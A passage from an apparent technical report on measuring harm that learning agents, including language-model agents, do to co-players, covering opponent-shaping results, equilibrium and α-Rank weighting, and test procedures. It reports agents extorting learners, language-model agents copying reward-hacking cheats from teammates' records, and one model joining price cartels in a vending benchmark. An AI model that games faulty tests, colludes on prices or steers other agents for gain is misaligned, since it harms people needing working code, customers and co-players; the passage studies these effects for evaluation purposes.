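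The naive learner lowers LOLA's payoff by 0.21 without trying to steer it, simply because it cooperates less than a second LOLA agent would. The naive learner's own loss of 0.16 looks small only because the baseline is a game between two naive learners, which nearly always defect on each other. The naive learner's payoff of −2.14 is still the lowest in the tournament.

### How much depends on a few cells

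The M-FOS row of the tournament mixes results from two versions of the agent, one trained with PPO and the other with a genetic algorithm. For each opponent, Lu and colleagues' main table shows the result of whichever version earned more. Their appendix gives the two versions' results separately, with ten runs of each experiment and no confidence intervals.

| Learner | Harm in the main table | Harm from the PPO version | Harm from the genetic version |
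|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.29 |
| LOLA | 1.00 | −0.07 | 1.00 |
| M-MAML | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

The main table reports the best M-FOS result in each row, which in all three rows came from the more harmful version. This reasonably shows what a developer could do with a known opponent and time to train both versions against it, but it overstates what someone would find by testing either version alone.

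The equilibrium is fragile too. In the PPO results, M-FOS earns −1.01 against itself and LOLA earns −1.02 against M-FOS, so M-FOS is the best reply to itself by only 0.01. If LOLA's score were 0.03 higher, the equilibrium in which both players use the same mix would be 75% M-FOS and 25% LOLA. We can't tell which case is true from ten runs without intervals. The appendix has no result for two genetic versions playing each other, so we can't calculate an equilibrium for that table.

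There is a further doubt about the −1.01, because it comes from agents that trained differently. Lu and colleagues started them against naive learners, then gradually replaced the naive learners with other M-FOS agents. Lee and colleagues later retrained M-FOS for their own prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Two copies that had trained only against naive learners did no better together than two naive learners, while copies that had trained against each other cooperated.

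The equilibrium depends on this one cell. Suppose the M-FOS agents that exploit the other algorithms would defect on each other and earn −2. M-MAML, which earns −1.86 against M-FOS, would then be a better reply to M-FOS than M-FOS itself. With the rest of the main table unchanged, the equilibrium would be 78% M-FOS and 22% M-MAML, and players would average −1.71 instead of −1.01. A tester should therefore calculate the diagonal payoffs using the same trained agents as in the rest of the row, or enter the differently trained versions as separate strategies.

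### Weighting the co-players

Summarizing the harm M-FOS does in one number requires deciding how often it meets each learner. The simplest choice is to weight all learners equally, but the average then depends on which algorithms someone happened to include, as it does with any panel of co-players.

Equilibrium weights remove that problem, but they can hide harm, which is worse for a harm test. In the main table, everyone at equilibrium uses M-FOS, so the three learners that M-FOS harms get no weight. M-FOS does no harm to its own copy by definition, so the weighted harm is zero.

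Switching a population from LOLA to M-FOS hurts the people who switch late, even if M-FOS is the best choice against everything and nobody is left to exploit once everyone uses it. A population that uses only LOLA averages −1.09, and one that uses only M-FOS averages −1.01. Halfway through the switch, the remaining LOLA users meet M-FOS half the time and average −1.59. Comparing only the averages before and after the switch misses this loss. Some users may never switch, because they don't know they are being exploited or can't afford to train a shaper.

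Evolutionary weights describe which algorithms would survive if players copied whoever did better. The best-known method is α-Rank, from Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*. It imagines a population of m players who all use the same algorithm until one of them switches to another. Players then compare payoffs in pairs and tend to copy the higher earner. New switches are so rare that the newcomer either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one. It takes over with probability

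$$\rho=\frac{1-e^{-\alpha d}}{1-e^{-m\alpha d}}$$

where d is the newcomer's payoff minus the payoff of the algorithm already in use, and α sets how strongly players respond to the difference. If d is zero, the probability is 1/m. Repeating this for every pair of algorithms gives the share of time the population spends on each, and that share is the algorithm's score.

With m = 50 and α = 0.1, the values in Omidshafiei and colleagues' introductory examples, one M-FOS user among 49 naive learners takes over the population with probability 0.15, while one naive learner among 49 M-FOS users does so with probability 0.00005. On the main table, the population spends more than 99% of its time on M-FOS, so α-Rank shows almost as little of the harm as the equilibrium does.

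In the PPO results, however, LOLA earns −1.02 against M-FOS and M-FOS earns −1.03 against LOLA. Users of the method are supposed to raise α until the ranking stops changing, and with a large enough α, that 0.01 difference puts LOLA first.

Another weakness of this version of α-Rank, for a single population and a symmetric two-player game, is that it compares what two algorithms earn from each other but ignores what each earns with its own copy. This can rank algorithms badly, as it does in Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, where a crash gives each driver −100 and no other outcome gives anyone less than −1. When M-FOS can't choose its starting policy, LOLA outscores every other algorithm head to head. With the same m and α, the population would spend about 99% of its time on LOLA, although two LOLA agents crash so often that they average −85.96. Omidshafiei and colleagues' general version,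 with a separate population for each player, accounts for these crashes because it compares payoffs against the same opponent.

The remaining option is to weight learners by how often the agent is likely to meet them. Li and Wellman prefer equilibrium opponents because obviously flawed ones should be rarer in practice, but they add that a tester with reason to expect opponents with particular flaws should measure performance against those. In a test for harm, flawed learners most need protection, and a tester who knows which learners people use has reason to expect particular flaws.

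The table below compares these choices. Its expected mix, which is invented, is 80% naive learners, 10% LOLA and 10% M-MAML. The equal-shares row includes M-FOS itself, with a harm of zero.

| Co-players that M-FOS meets | Average harm, main table | PPO version | Genetic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of all four algorithms | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 | Not known |
| Expected mix | 0.30 | 0.16 | −0.06 |

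The expected mix is the best main weighting for a decision about deployment, provided the tester sets the shares before seeing the results. The tester should also report the equilibrium, because it suggests which algorithms people would move towards if they could choose freely. But even with the right shares, an average can hide a severe loss. The genetic version slightly benefits the average co-player in this mix but lowers each LOLA agent's score by a full point per round. The tester should report the largest loss to any one learner alongside the weighted average.

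## Testing language-model agents that learn

To build a payoff table for learning algorithms, the tester needs to know how each player learns. An agent built on a large language model can learn in three places, so the tester first has to find out where the learning happens.

| Where the agent learns | What changes | How long the change lasts | How to prevent it in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's parameters, through further training | Until someone trains the model again | Use one saved version of the model |
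| Stored memory | Notes or records that the agent reads in later sessions | Until someone edits or deletes them | Restore the starting notes before each session |
| Current text | The record of the interaction in the model's prompt | Until the interaction ends | Start a new conversation, or cut the record short |

Keeping the weights fixed prevents only the first kind of learning. Suppose a company's purchasing agent bargains with the same seller's agent every week and makes a note after each deal. If the seller cuts its price whenever the purchasing agent accepts quickly, the purchasing agent will soon note that accepting quickly gets it lower prices. The seller can then raise its prices, having steered the purchasing agent without any change to that agent's weights.

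Some tests already let agents learn from notes. In *Blueprint-Bench 2*, by the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, a model draws floor plans of 50 apartments one after another and uses a notepad to carry insights from one to the next.

The current text is the easiest of the three to overlook. An agent that starts every episode in a new conversation with the same notes counts as frozen, but it can still learn within an episode. Halfway through an episode of 100 rounds, it can read the first 50 and work out what its partner rewards, and the partner can influence what it concludes. If the tester plays several episodes in one conversation, the agent isn't frozen, because it can also read the earlier episodes.

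### ShapeLLM steers a model that updates its weights

Garcia Segura and colleagues (ICLR 2026) studied a co-player that learns by updating its weights. Their method, ShapeLLM, adapts Shaper to transformers, the networks behind most language models. Transformers lack the recurrent memory that Shaper relies on, so ShapeLLM puts its record of the trial in the prompt.

Both players are copies of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Both players' prompts give the payoffs and the last round's moves, and the shaper's prompt also includes a running count of outcomes. Each model replies with one letter, such as C or D. A player that gives any other reply receives a penalty, and the round isn't added to the record. A trial is five episodes of 20 rounds, and both players train with PPO.

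The researchers used four standard games and a modified prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who hunts hare gets some payoff no matter what the other does. The shaper's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Game (first action, second action) | Both choose the first | Only the learner chooses the second | Only the shaper chooses the second | Both choose the second |
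|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate, defect) | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Matching pennies (heads, tails) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Chicken (swerve, go straight) | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | −5, −5 |
| Stag hunt (stag, hare) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 6, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The next table gives average payoffs per round after training. Each result with a shaper comes from five training runs, and each baseline comes from five or ten.

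| Game | Learner with another naive learner | Learner with the shaper | Shaper | Harm to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 0.10 | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| Matching pennies | 0.03 | −0.99 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 1.01 | 2.98 | 0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 | −2.66 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 2.86 | 5.88 | −1.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96, more than the 3.67 that a fixed extortioner could get from a learner that best responds. This was possible only because the learner was not best responding. During training, the shaper cut its own cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. By the end the learner almost never defected, so it probably had too little experience of defection to discover that defecting would earn it more.

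The shaper averaged 0.99 in matching pennies, which means it won more than 99% of rounds. For this game, the researchers cut the naive learners' learning rate to a tenth of its usual value, because at the usual rate two of them settled into fixed choices. The lower rate may also have helped the shaper, since a slow learner stays predictable for longer.

The Chicken average combines two different outcomes. Each baseline pair ended with one driver always swerving and earning 1 while the other went straight and earned 3. When paired with the shaper, the learner was always the one that swerved. This lost the learner 2 if it would otherwise have gone straight, and nothing if it would have swerved anyway.

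These scores barely changed in matches of 50 or 100 rounds, but they come from pairs that trained together, so they don't show what a finished shaper would do to a new learner. A tester who receives a finished language-model agent should pair it with new learners, as Khan and colleagues did with Shaper.

### Information, starting policies and wording

Garcia Segura and colleagues checked whether the shaper's extra information could explain its advantage. They trained pairs of naive learners in which one player also saw counts of the outcomes so far in the episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players still earned 1.00, and in matching pennies, both stayed near zero.

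In Chicken, however, the better-informed player averaged 2.60 and its partner 1.38. The starting policies caused this gap. In 40% of rounds at the beginning of training, the better-informed player went straight and its partner swerved. The researchers then gave the partner different action letters, which made the opposite outcome common at the start. With this change, the better-informed player earned 1.00 in every run and its partner earned 3.00.

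The counts in this control reset after every episode, while the shaper's counts cover the whole trial. The experiment therefore rules out the effect of a longer record within an episode, but it doesn't show what a player with trial-long counts would do if training rewarded it for only one episode at a time.

The researchers also varied the letters to create learners with different starting policies. They searched all 325 pairs of capital letters for those that made the untrained model choose the first action about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model cooperated on its first move with probability 0.60 when the actions were labelled H and K, and 0.12 when they were labelled I and X.

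The shapers exploited all three kinds of learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learners ended up earning between 0.01 and 0.07 per round, and those that were most cooperative at the start earned the least. But the researchers trained a new shaper for each learner and often changed the shaper's training settings. The results therefore show what a developer can do to a known co-player, but they don't show how a single shaper would affect all three.

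The layout of the prompt mattered more. When the prompt gave the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in a table instead of a sentence, the learner earned 0.53 and the shaper 3.50. If two naive learners would still earn 1.00 with that prompt, the harm falls from 0.90 to 0.47. When the prompt listed the actions in reverse order, the learner earned 0.02, but the researchers had to add a reward for exploration because both players initially cooperated almost every time. A tester should therefore vary the action labels and the wording, and test the evaluated agent and the baseline on the same versions.

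### The same method can help the learner

In the stag hunt, 90% of the baseline pairs settled on hunting hare. With a shaper, every pair learned to hunt stag, and the learner gained 2.66 points per round. The shaper had no reason to exploit the learner here, because the same outcome was best for both.

How much the learner earns depends heavily on the shaper's reward. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the learner's payoffs unchanged. The shaper then led the learner to cooperate and kept cooperating itself, so the learner earned 2.86, up from 0.10 when the shaper had its original payoffs.

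The researchers considered rewarding the shaper for the pair's total payoff, but found that this moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the learner defects. The learner would then earn 4 per round and the shaper would earn 0 in the game.

### Extorting a learner with fixed weights

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues studied *in-context learning*, in which an agent changes its play in response to everything that has happened in the episode so far, without changing its weights. Their agents are small recurrent networks, not language models, but they share this important ability with language models.

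The game is a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator gets −1. The researchers built up their explanation in stages:

1. They trained an agent against partners with randomly drawn policies. Each partner remembered only the last round and never changed its policy. The agent couldn't see which policy it faced, so it learned to work this out from the partner's moves and switch to a good response within the episode.
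2. They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, steering its adaptation towards cooperation on unfair terms.
3. They took two of these extortioners and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within an episode, and later weight updates made both more cooperative from the start.
4. They trained new agents from the beginning in a mixed group, with half of the episodes against another learning agent and half against random fixed policies. These agents learned to cooperate with each other.

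The second stage matters most for a test of harm. A tester who checked only the victim's weights would call the victim frozen, but the new agent profited from the way the victim adapted. The new agent earned about 1.25 per round when trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and about 0.9 when trained with the researchers' own method, which predicts how the game will continue before each move.

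When one player averages 1.25 in this game, the other can average at most 0.5, so the A2C agent's victim got no more than half the payoff for mutual cooperation. Weis and colleagues don't compare the victim's payoff with what it would earn beside a reference agent, so we can't calculate the harm against that baseline. They suspect that the A2C agent may have found a complicated trick that works on this particular victim, because its behaviour looked less regular than ordinary extortion.

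The move from extortion to cooperation is less reliable than the extortion itself. Pairs of A2C extortioners became more cooperative at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. Cooperation also depended on the variety of agents in the mixed group. Agents that trained only with other learning agents ended in mutual defection.

Language models also adapt to their input, and their training text comes from many sources, so Weis and colleagues expect similar behaviour from them. The prediction is reasonable, but the paper's experiments don't test it.

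### Bad habits are not the same as lost payoff

Agents can also pick up habits from peers that aren't trying to steer them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial language models whose weights stayed fixed. The experiments used the programming problems described earlier, where only code that broke the rules could pass a faulty test. In the team experiments, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier submissions.

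A single accepted cheat in the record often spread the behaviour, raising the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for one model, from 9% to 86% for another and from 17% to 58% for a third. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A tester who used only one model as the co-player could therefore find that cheating spreads to almost all agents or to none, depending on the model.

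The record seems to influence agents in two ways, by showing them a method that works and by suggesting that the team allows it. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated.

To test whether the habit lasts, Vaid also gave agents a second problem with an empty record. One experiment continued the same conversation. In another, a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

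| What carried over to the second problem | Cheated again after seeing an accepted cheat | Cheated after an empty record | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 70% | 32% | 38 points |
| The first agent's notes | 39% | 32% | 7 points |

With 168 cases in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 7-point difference is about −3 to 17 points, so the notes may have carried nothing over. In a separate experiment, cheating spread through networks of 256 agents on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem. The strong habit weakened or disappeared once the evidence for it was no longer in the current text.

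This study measures rule-breaking, not lost payoff. An agent that copies its teammate's cheat gets its work accepted, so it would have gained from the example if acceptance were its payoff. The loss falls on whoever needed working code. A learner can also be exploited by an extortioner without ever breaking a rule. A tester should therefore record a co-player's conduct and payoff separately, and shouldn't count a bad habit as harm to the co-player unless it also leaves the co-player worse off.

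### What small models and simple games leave open

Garcia Segura and colleagues used a single small model, which could reply with only one letter per move and had no room to reason first. The agents couldn't make offers, promises or threats, which are the obvious ways for a language model to influence another agent. Talking might make steering easier, or it might help the learner recognise that it was being steered. The researchers also say they don't know whether larger models would be harder to steer or better at steering.

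*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that size alone protects a model. It tested language models against programmed opponents in a seeker-hider game. Against the most sophisticated opponent, which models how another agent learns, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while a version with 72 billion scored −13.0 and −16.1. The comparisons mix different prompts and software, so they don't establish that larger models do worse. They also measure scores in play rather than changes caused by co-training.

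Exploitation is also unusually easy to see in two-action games, because a learner that cooperates while its partner defects has lost out. In a negotiation over price, quality and delivery dates, an agent might accept a worse price for good reasons, so the tester would need to know the value of the whole deal to calculate a loss.

### A simulated year with rivals

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is one of the few long simulations with published results for every competitor. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email, setting prices and handling refunds. The year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model has tools for notes and reminders. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can trade or cooperate, but each is judged on its own bank balance.

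Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives three models' average final balances over four Arena games and over six years of playing alone.

| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −$3,898 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −$1,141 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −$2,607 |

All three earned less with rivals nearby, as we would expect when three machines share a location. The figures don't show that any model steered another. To test whether GPT-6 Sol harmed the other two, Andon Labs would need to replace it with a reference agent and compare what Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 earned with and without it. It would also need more than four games, because chance could account for Claude Opus 5.5's fall. Published margins of error for the ten leading models on the single-player leaderboard range from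 about $400 to $2,100.

Rivals' balances also don't show the harm to customers, who pay more when sellers collude. Andon Labs reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

### Running the test across sessions

The co-training procedure needs a few changes when the learner is a language-model agent:

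1. Fix the model version, the prompts and the tools for both agents, because a provider's update in the middle of a test would change the weights.
2. Leave both agents' memory on, in the form in which people will use it.
3. Run several sessions with the same partner, and save the co-player's notes and conversation after each one.
4. Record what every rival earned in every session, and record any broken rules separately.
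5. Repeat the sessions with a reference partner, using the same starting notes.

The frozen arms of the four-arm design use the same model, but the tester restores its starting notes and starts a new conversation before each session. The co-player can still adapt within a long session. To prevent this too, the tester must limit how much of the current session the co-player can read.

After the last session, the tester can make three copies of the co-player to find out where it stored what it learned. The first copy continues the old conversation, the second starts a new conversation with the saved notes, and the third starts a new conversation with the original notes. The tester then pairs each copy with the same new partner, and does the same with matching copies of the co-player that trained with the reference agent.

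A loss that appears only in the continued conversation came from that conversation's text, and the user can end it by starting a new one. If the loss also appears with the saved notes, someone has to correct or delete those notes. A loss that remains with the original notes can only come from the weights, so the developer would have to retrain the model or restore an earlier version.

Long sessions make these comparisons expensive. Andon Labs puts the cost of a simulated year at $104 for GPT-6 Sol and $476 for Claude Opus 5.5. A tester could measure what GPT-6 Sol does to Claude Opus 5.5 by using a second copy of Claude Opus 5.5 as the baseline partner. If each model costs as much in a shared game as alone, 20 one-year games with each partner would cost about $31,000. Testing learning across sessions would cost several times that, because each pair would have to play several years. A tester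 with a smaller budget should shorten the sessions before reducing their number, because learning carried in notes can't show up until the second session.
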